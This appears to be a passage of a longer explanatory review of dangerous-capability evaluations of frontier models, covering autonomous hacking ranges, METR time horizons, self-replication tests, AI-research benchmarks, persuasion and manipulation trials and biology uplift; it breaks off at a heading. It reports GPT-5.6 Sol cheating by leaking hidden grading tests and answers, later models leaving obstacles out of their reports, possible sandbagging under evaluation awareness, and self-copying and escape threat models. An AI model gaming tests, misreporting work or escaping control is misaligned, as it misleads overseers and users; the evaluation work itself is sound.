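The UK AI Security Institute first built two ranges, a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. Counting completed steps shows progress long before any model finishes an attack. On the company network, the institute's researchers found that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which required no special skill from the person running the model, improved results by up to 59%. The best single run reached step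 22.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and that a newer version succeeded in six. The newer version was also the first model to complete the industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. For GPT-5.5 on the company network, Yellow reports three successes in ten attempts, while Digital Watch reports two.

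The models had two large advantages in these tests. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for them to find. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the company network also had no active defences.

Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, uses a set of ten long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so this set may also soon be too easy.

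### Zero Energy

The institute's next range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted attack route. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it over five months with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The builders considered how attackers might get in and followed many standard defensive practices, so any route that remained was one they had missed or had failed to close.

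The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, which worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
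| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

A fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months it took to build the network, which is a different job from breaking into it. The institute did not time human attackers. Comparing the two Astra models is more informative. Both had a perfect record, but the newer one needed only a little over a third of the time, so time and cost can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do.

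Sol's failure fits OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reported in July that the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. The institute cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The institute was also struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

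Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably get through this network. A model with a true success rate of 75% would have a perfect record only about 3% of the time. But every run was on the same network. If its builders overlooked one serious weakness, a model that is good at finding that weakness will succeed every time, and the result will be weak evidence of how the model would do on a network with different mistakes.

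Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration also made the task easier, because it gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore provides strong evidence about moving through a network but much weaker evidence about getting into one from outside. The invented hospital gang already had access to office computers, so the ability that matters in its case is moving through the network. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

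Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which may have held them back, and the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It has not yet tested other companies' models on this range, so the results do not show whether OpenAI is ahead.

The largest omission is human defenders. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watched for intruders and responded. A real team might notice an attack during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed and shut the attacker out. Irregular's shorter tests suggest that this could matter, because Astra succeeded in only 52% of attempts at evading detection, compared with every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sol scored 51% on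 evasion, so Astra barely improved on it in this skill despite large improvements elsewhere.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated defender that changed a network's settings during an attack reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The company developed the defender, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and the attackers in its tests were not the Astra models. Still, the wide range suggests that a score from an undefended network is a poor predictor of results on a defended one.

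### Attacks on current real software

In realistic tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model works on software that people rely on today, without being told where a flaw is or whether one exists. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, an intermediate step toward such tests, has 22 tasks based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. The model receives the source code and has to retrieve a flag. Astra solved ten tasks and Sol solved one.

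OpenAI's experts then supervised Astra as it attacked widely used products, including a browser and an operating system kernel. They gave it a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that work on parts of a task. The experts checked the results and could step in for safety, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. In ordinary security work with AI, a person often supplies that direction and stops the model from wasting time on dead ends.

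Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. An attacker would first need access to such an account.

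These results show that Astra can do work that few people can, on software whose makers have tried hard to prevent it. OpenAI gives no success rate across repeated attempts or a fixed set of targets, so readers can't tell how often Astra would succeed. OpenAI also withholds the names of the products because other people's computers may still have the flaws. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test. As the simpler tests became saturated, OpenAI came to rely more on this kind of evidence, which is more realistic but harder to compare across models.

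Irregular's FrontierCyber partly fills that gap. It has 226 tasks on current software and hardware, with no planted vulnerabilities. Each task gives the model a goal that testers can verify and requires it to either find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 tasks and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
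| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels match the models' results poorly. Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. As with the biology questions, what people find difficult is not always difficult for a model. The zero on Elite tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only seven such tasks. A model with a 25% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 13% of the time.

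Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. In the browser task, Irregular had disabled the sandbox, a layer that confines the damage when one part of a browser fails. An attacker would need a second exploit to get past an active sandbox. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's experts did observe such attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox. Both findings can be true because the targets and conditions differed. Irregular kept Astra off the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access, dozens of subagents and, for the browser, 41 hours in total. Irregular's result therefore does not rule out that Astra would break into hardened software with more resources, and OpenAI's two successes do not establish that it could do so across many products.

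## Long tasks without human help: autonomy, self-copying and AI research

Models can do some long tasks, such as a network attack, without help. Testers also measure this ability in general, because a model that works unsupervised for many hours could cause harm before anyone notices. In early evaluations, "autonomy" meant a model's ability to do three things: complete long tasks alone, survive and copy itself across computers, and do AI research.

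A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Simple computer worms have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, while a model that can finish a day's programming may have no way to pay for a server. Even a model that can't complete long tasks could speed up AI research by helping people with many short ones. The harms differ too. A model that copies itself could keep running after its developer tries to shut it down, whereas a model that does AI research could help its developer build stronger models faster than anyone can test them. METR, a research non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, treats "rogue replication" and the automation of AI research as separate threat models, but uses the ability to complete long tasks as evidence about both.

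### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR summarises this ability in one number, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can keep running. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

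METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, if two people succeed in four and nine hours, the length is six hours, the square root of 4 × 9. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or times from its own quality checks.

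The model then attempts each task six times through a scaffold, with limits on time and tokens. Software and people look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to 16. It can take this form:

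p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure (failures per success) by e^b.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.82. A 32-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the model fails about 3.3 times for each success and has a 23% chance of success. To succeed 80% of the time, or four times for each failure, it needs tasks 2.3 doublings below the horizon, which are about 1.6 hours long. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be under two and a half minutes long.

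The same model can therefore handle tasks that take a person a working day, an hour and a half or a couple of minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The slope also matters. A second model with the same 8-hour horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours, more than twice the first model's, but it would succeed on a 32-hour task only 8% of the time. The second model would be better for a user who needs dependable work, though someone who can tolerate many failures for one large success would prefer the first.

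### What 50% success looks like

METR finds that a 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks that a model always completes, tasks it never completes and tasks it completes only sometimes. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

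This affects how much a user gains by trying again. If every task were a coin toss, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest are coin tosses, a second attempt raises the rate from 50% to only about 58%, and further attempts can't raise it above two thirds.

METR also requires each task to be a single piece of work that people could not easily divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task. Repairing a complicated program might count as a single task of many hours, because each repair can reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

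### Longer horizons and too few long tasks

In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 for both rogue replication and AI research. A short horizon supports such a conclusion because a model that usually fails at a day's work is unlikely to run a research programme or maintain itself on other people's computers for long, but this argument weakens as horizons grow.

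Time horizons grew quickly. The Decoder reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, a result METR added to its list in May 2026. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days, according to METR (2026). At that pace, going from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours and 42 minutes to 16 hours would take more than 16 months, or about nine months if we start from the top of the range for that model. METR published the two results less than six months apart.

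Progress was therefore probably faster than the old trend, but the size of the increase is uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to measure it. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also less certain, because when METR introduced the current collection in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

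Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. Having ten people each spend 40 hours on one task would take 400 hours of paid expert work, and some of them might fail, leaving METR with no completion time from those attempts.

### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made the measurement harder still in June 2026, when METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about METR's secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

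METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

How cheating is counted matters this much because the curve depends on where failures begin. If a model does well on short tasks and cheats on many long ones, counting the cheating as failure makes the curve fall steeply among the long tasks. Counting it as success leaves few failures, so the curve reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond any task in the collection. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

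When runs with cheating are counted as failures, as is usual, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That may underestimate Sol, which might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting those runs as successes almost certainly overestimates it, because finding the answer in hidden source code is weak evidence that a model can do the work. Cheating rates can also depend on the wording of the prompts and tasks, so a different scaffold might have given a different result.

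METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than METR's own measurement would be, because OpenAI supplied the scores and the trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it.

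### Tests of self-copying

To copy itself, a model must obtain its own weights, get access to computers, install a working copy on them and keep it running. Testers cannot safely let a model try all of this on the open internet, so they test the parts separately. *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests these four abilities with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

The institute tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of copying itself. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, given ten attempts at each task. When only the hardest version of the tasks was counted, its success rate was above 50% on nine groups. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled with the identity checks that companies run on new customers and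 with setting up copies that would keep running.

Ten attempts are generous because a practice system resets after each failure, while a failed attempt to steal weights from a company might alert its security team. A model that can do each part may also fail at the whole task. If it had a 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, and the chances were independent, it would succeed in all four only 13% of the time. But it could retry steps where failure goes unnoticed, and a person could help it with the hardest steps.

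In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported success rates above 60% for two leading models on its self-replication tests, though the institute thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. These results are about a year old, and models' hacking skills have improved greatly since. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a case of self-copying, because an agent can act elsewhere while its weights stay on its developer's computers.

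The four areas matter less when a model's weights are public. In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The virus uses openly available models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics chips to work out how to spread further. Software like this doesn't need to steal weights from a developer or pay for computing power.

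The prototype is good evidence that self-sustaining AI software is possible with models well below the frontier. It is weaker evidence about the threat that RepliBench addresses, in which a model escapes its developer's control. People designed the virus to spread and supplied the software around the model. A frontier model that tried to copy itself would have to escape a better-protected company on its own, and it would probably need much more powerful computers.

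### Five tests of AI research

OpenAI also tests for an ability it calls AI self-improvement. It introduced its current set of five tests with GPT-5.6 Sol because models had nearly saturated one of the older tests, and another turned out to include problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

| Test | What the model has to do | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix faults in OpenAI's own experiments | Problems solved, out of 41 |
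| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correct results and speed |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality in less time | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model within five hours | Share of the gap to a finished version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

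The debugging test is the closest to a researcher's ordinary work. Its problems come from real experiments at OpenAI, and experienced researchers there needed hours or days to solve them. In six further tasks, the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to show early signs of research ability because it requires a model to search through a lot of information but not to build new infrastructure.

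In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on this test, equivalent to 32 of 41 problems. This was meaningfully better than Sol's score but below the indicative threshold for High. OpenAI said the remaining failures showed that debugging was "not fully solved".

In NanoGPT, the tested model gets one powerful graphics chip and a working program for training a small language model. The score is the fraction of the original training time that the tested model saves. For example, cutting training from 100 minutes to 60 would score 40%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the small model about 3.6 times as fast as the original program. Astra did better than Sol. OpenAI cautions that the result does not show that a model can design and run the training of a frontier model, which involves far more computers and many more things that can fail.

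PostTrainBench Lite gives the tested model a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training for particular uses. The tested model has five hours to train it to score higher on a test of mathematics, programming or the use of software tools, and chooses the data and training method itself. The result is the share of the gap it closes between the base model's score and that of a finished reference version. If the base model scores 20, the reference version scores 70 and the newly trained version scores 50, the tested model has closed 30 of the 50 points and gets 0.6. Results are capped at 1, so beating the reference version earns no extra credit. An AI judge gives zero to any run in which it detects cheating, such as training on the test's own questions.

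MLE-Bench Revised compares models with strong solutions that OpenAI generated using extra computing power. The model can submit up to three answers, see how each scores on the hidden data and improve the next one. That resembles a data-science competition more than research, where nobody can look up how close an idea is to the right answer.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

On November 17, less than 11 weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol does not. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. Mowshowitz had expected the rating because of the model's underlying abilities and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it.

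The change in level between September and November is compatible with steady progress and may reflect a fairly small change in ability. GPT-6 Astra had already solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems, so if OpenAI kept the same problems and threshold, a model could have moved from below High to High by solving between one and nine more. If OpenAI instead drew a new set of 41 equally difficult problems, chance alone would typically move the score by two or three problems at a success rate near 78%.

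OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. This casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because a model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform. Cheating can still produce a false pass, as Sol's results show, so checks for forbidden shortcuts are especially important for a High rating.

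### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. They come with clear instructions and the information needed, and a program can grade the results. Employees often start with an unclear request, depend on other people and produce work that only a colleague can judge. METR found in its original research that models did worse on messier tasks. Automatic scoring can also miss faults, since code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain. In later work, METR found that models' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

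METR's human times come from contractors who start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would usually finish sooner, so an 8-hour horizon corresponds to less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work, even for software. However, the geometric mean of the human times may understate how long people need, because it leaves out those who failed, many of whom would have taken longer than those who succeeded.

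Tidy tests can still be good evidence of progress. METR found that horizons in other fields were growing at similar exponential rates, although their lengths differed widely. This suggests that a horizon measured on tidy tests is a better guide to how fast models are improving at other work than to how long a task they can complete there. A model whose horizon doubles has probably become more useful in many fields, but it may be able to do days of work in one field and only minutes in another.

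AI research may suffer less from this problem than most jobs, because many of its results are easy to measure, such as how fast a training program runs or whether a low-level program for a chip gives correct results. A company could let a model try thousands of changes and keep those that improve the measured result, so even a low success rate could be valuable. NanoGPT and KernelGen 1P test this kind of work fairly directly.

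Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth studying, notice when a surprising result comes from a mistake and judge whether a success on a small model will hold for a large one. None of the five tests covers the choice of research questions. The debugging test comes closest to measuring whether a model notices mistakes, but most of its problems begin after someone has realised something is wrong. In real research, a fault may go unnoticed for weeks because the results look plausible.

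If a company's researchers have to do this part themselves, their time limits how much a model can speed up research, even if the model completes every tidy task instantly. Eliminating the time spent on tidy tasks would make a project a little over three times as fast if they take up 70% of it, and 20 times as fast if they take up 95%. The five tests measure how well a model does tidy tasks, but not what share of research those tasks make up. Measuring the speed of research inside companies is a more direct way to find out how much a model speeds it up.

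Models also have to report their work honestly, because a person who delegates a long task cannot check every step. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An automatic grader that looks only at the finished program would not penalise these omissions. A researcher who trusted such a report could spend days building on an experiment that had not worked.

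## Experiments with people: persuasion and help for novices

To measure uplift, researchers run trials in which they randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or an alternative such as internet search. People who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model probably caused the difference.

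The size of the uplift depends on the comparison. In a hypothetical trial, three groups of 100 volunteers try a hard laboratory task and an easier one.

| Group | Successes on the hard task | Successes on the easier task |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | 20 |
| Internet | 4 | 50 |
| Internet and model | 8 | 65 |

On the hard task, the group with the model succeeds eight times as often as the group with no help, but only twice as often as the group with the internet. A company could truthfully report an eightfold increase or a gain of four percentage points from the same data. Ratios and differences can also rank tasks in opposite orders. Compared with the internet, the model doubles successes on the hard task, adding four, and raises them by only 30% on the easier task, adding 15.

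To estimate how many more people would succeed in the real world with a model's help, an analyst needs the difference in success rates between people with and without the model, and the number of people who try. The ratio of the two rates is more useful when the trial is much easier or harder than real life, provided that the model multiplies the success rate by about the same amount in both.

The right comparison group depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the High level in biology by how much a model helps novices beyond the tools available in 2021, so a group that can use the internet but not AI is a reasonable match. A developer that wants to know what a new model adds to those already public would need a comparison group that uses an older model.

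With eight successes against four, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +11 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out that the model adds nothing and the difference was due to chance.

### Changes in stated opinion

Persuasion is much easier to study than laboratory work, since an experiment can take place online in a few minutes. Experiments usually measure the change in participants' stated attitudes. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model instructed to argue for it, and rate it again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

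*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most advanced models, from 2024 and early 2025, moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

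The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

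Training also mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6. They also built a system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. It raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so safeguards applied only to frontier models would not prevent people from getting persuasive AI.

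*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested whether models persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. In August 2025, conversations with four models increased support for offering in-state college tuition to immigrants without legal status by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. Part of that gap may come from the extra time people spent on the subject with the models, since the advertisement lasted a minute at most. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest.

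These figures are not comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues because Chen and colleagues counted the people who ended up in favour. Someone who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted in full, whereas the same shift might be only a few points on a 0–100 scale. Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4.1 to use information reduced its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, so the best strategy may differ between models.

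Their 19,145 participants include those in a second experiment, run in November 2025 with newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Claude was again the most persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more.

### Models against skilled persuaders

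A skilled person in conversation is a tougher rival than an advertisement, because a person can answer objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The best human performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. Each effect below is relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

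| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations, a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 |
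| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours with a tool built around the winning AI | 9.7 |

The models beat every group by 4.1 to 8.2 points. Their advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An advantage in writing speed may not carry over to spoken conversation, which the experiments did not cover.

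Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

People may change a survey answer without changing what they do, so some experiments measure actions. In one part of the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

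*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. The main outcome was whether participants signed a real petition with their name and email address. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

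The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Fifteen is too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the second experiment gave a similar result. Of its eight strategies, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A developer that measures only attitudes could therefore miss a model that is good at mobilising supporters.

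### Manipulation and simulated campaigns

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation rather than persuasion in general, because persuading someone with sound evidence is not harmful in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt.

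Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side, a second talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, and a third talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by investing a bonus or giving it to a campaign group. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

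In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the two versions often changed beliefs and actions about equally, so a developer can't estimate a model's influence by counting how often it uses manipulative tactics. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on an outside group with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, because the model may have used them on people who were already resisting.

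The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test on one subject or in one country may not predict results elsewhere. The cards were one-sided too, so the studies measured what a conversation adds to biased text, not the full effect of biased information.

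Anthropic has a test of influence campaigns that uses no human subjects. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how a helpful-only model runs a whole campaign on a simulated social network with moderation and other obstacles. One of the two scenarios is an attempt to discourage voting. Anthropic reported that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks when tested without safeguards, and that its latest models refused nearly all the tasks when safeguards were in place.

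In an updated version of the test, the helpful-only version of the later Opus 5 remained "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", according to Anthropic. Because the test changed, it is hard to tell whether Opus 5 is weaker than the earlier models. A simulation like this can test whether a model can plan a campaign and keep it going despite moderation, but not whether the campaign would make real voters stay at home.

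### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the fields in which it tests models against capability thresholds and prepares matching safeguards. A category now has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
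- Nobody could cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet its criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to trace where content came from. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations.

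Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work there, argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves. They also point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. A developer can also observe a model's manipulative behaviour before release, when there are no real-world outcomes to measure.

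The main disagreement is over whether slow, widespread harm belongs in a framework built for catastrophes. OpenAI's last criterion suits an outbreak or a cyberattack much better than a gradual change in public opinion, however large. The experiments since then give some support to both companies. Models that beat professional persuaders are new since 2021. But if a campaign got one voter in 20 into a conversation and moved each by a lasting 1.9 points, the average across all voters would move by only about a tenth of a point. A rival campaign could also use the same models.

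This estimate assumes one conversation per voter. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the trials do not show what effect years of such conversations would have. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model could persuade the people responsible for auditing it. The model would need to influence only a few people at the right moment, so limited reach and fading effects would reduce this risk less. OpenAI covers part of it in a research category on models that undermine safeguards, but has not set capability thresholds for that category. Its decision is easier to defend for elections than for the oversight of AI.

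### Novices at a computer

The first biology trials measured plans and written answers. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other developers it compares, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

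*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work, with eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the models were all from before March 2026. Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. This is evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from a model, but not that they can carry out the procedures by hand.

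### Active Site's laboratory trial

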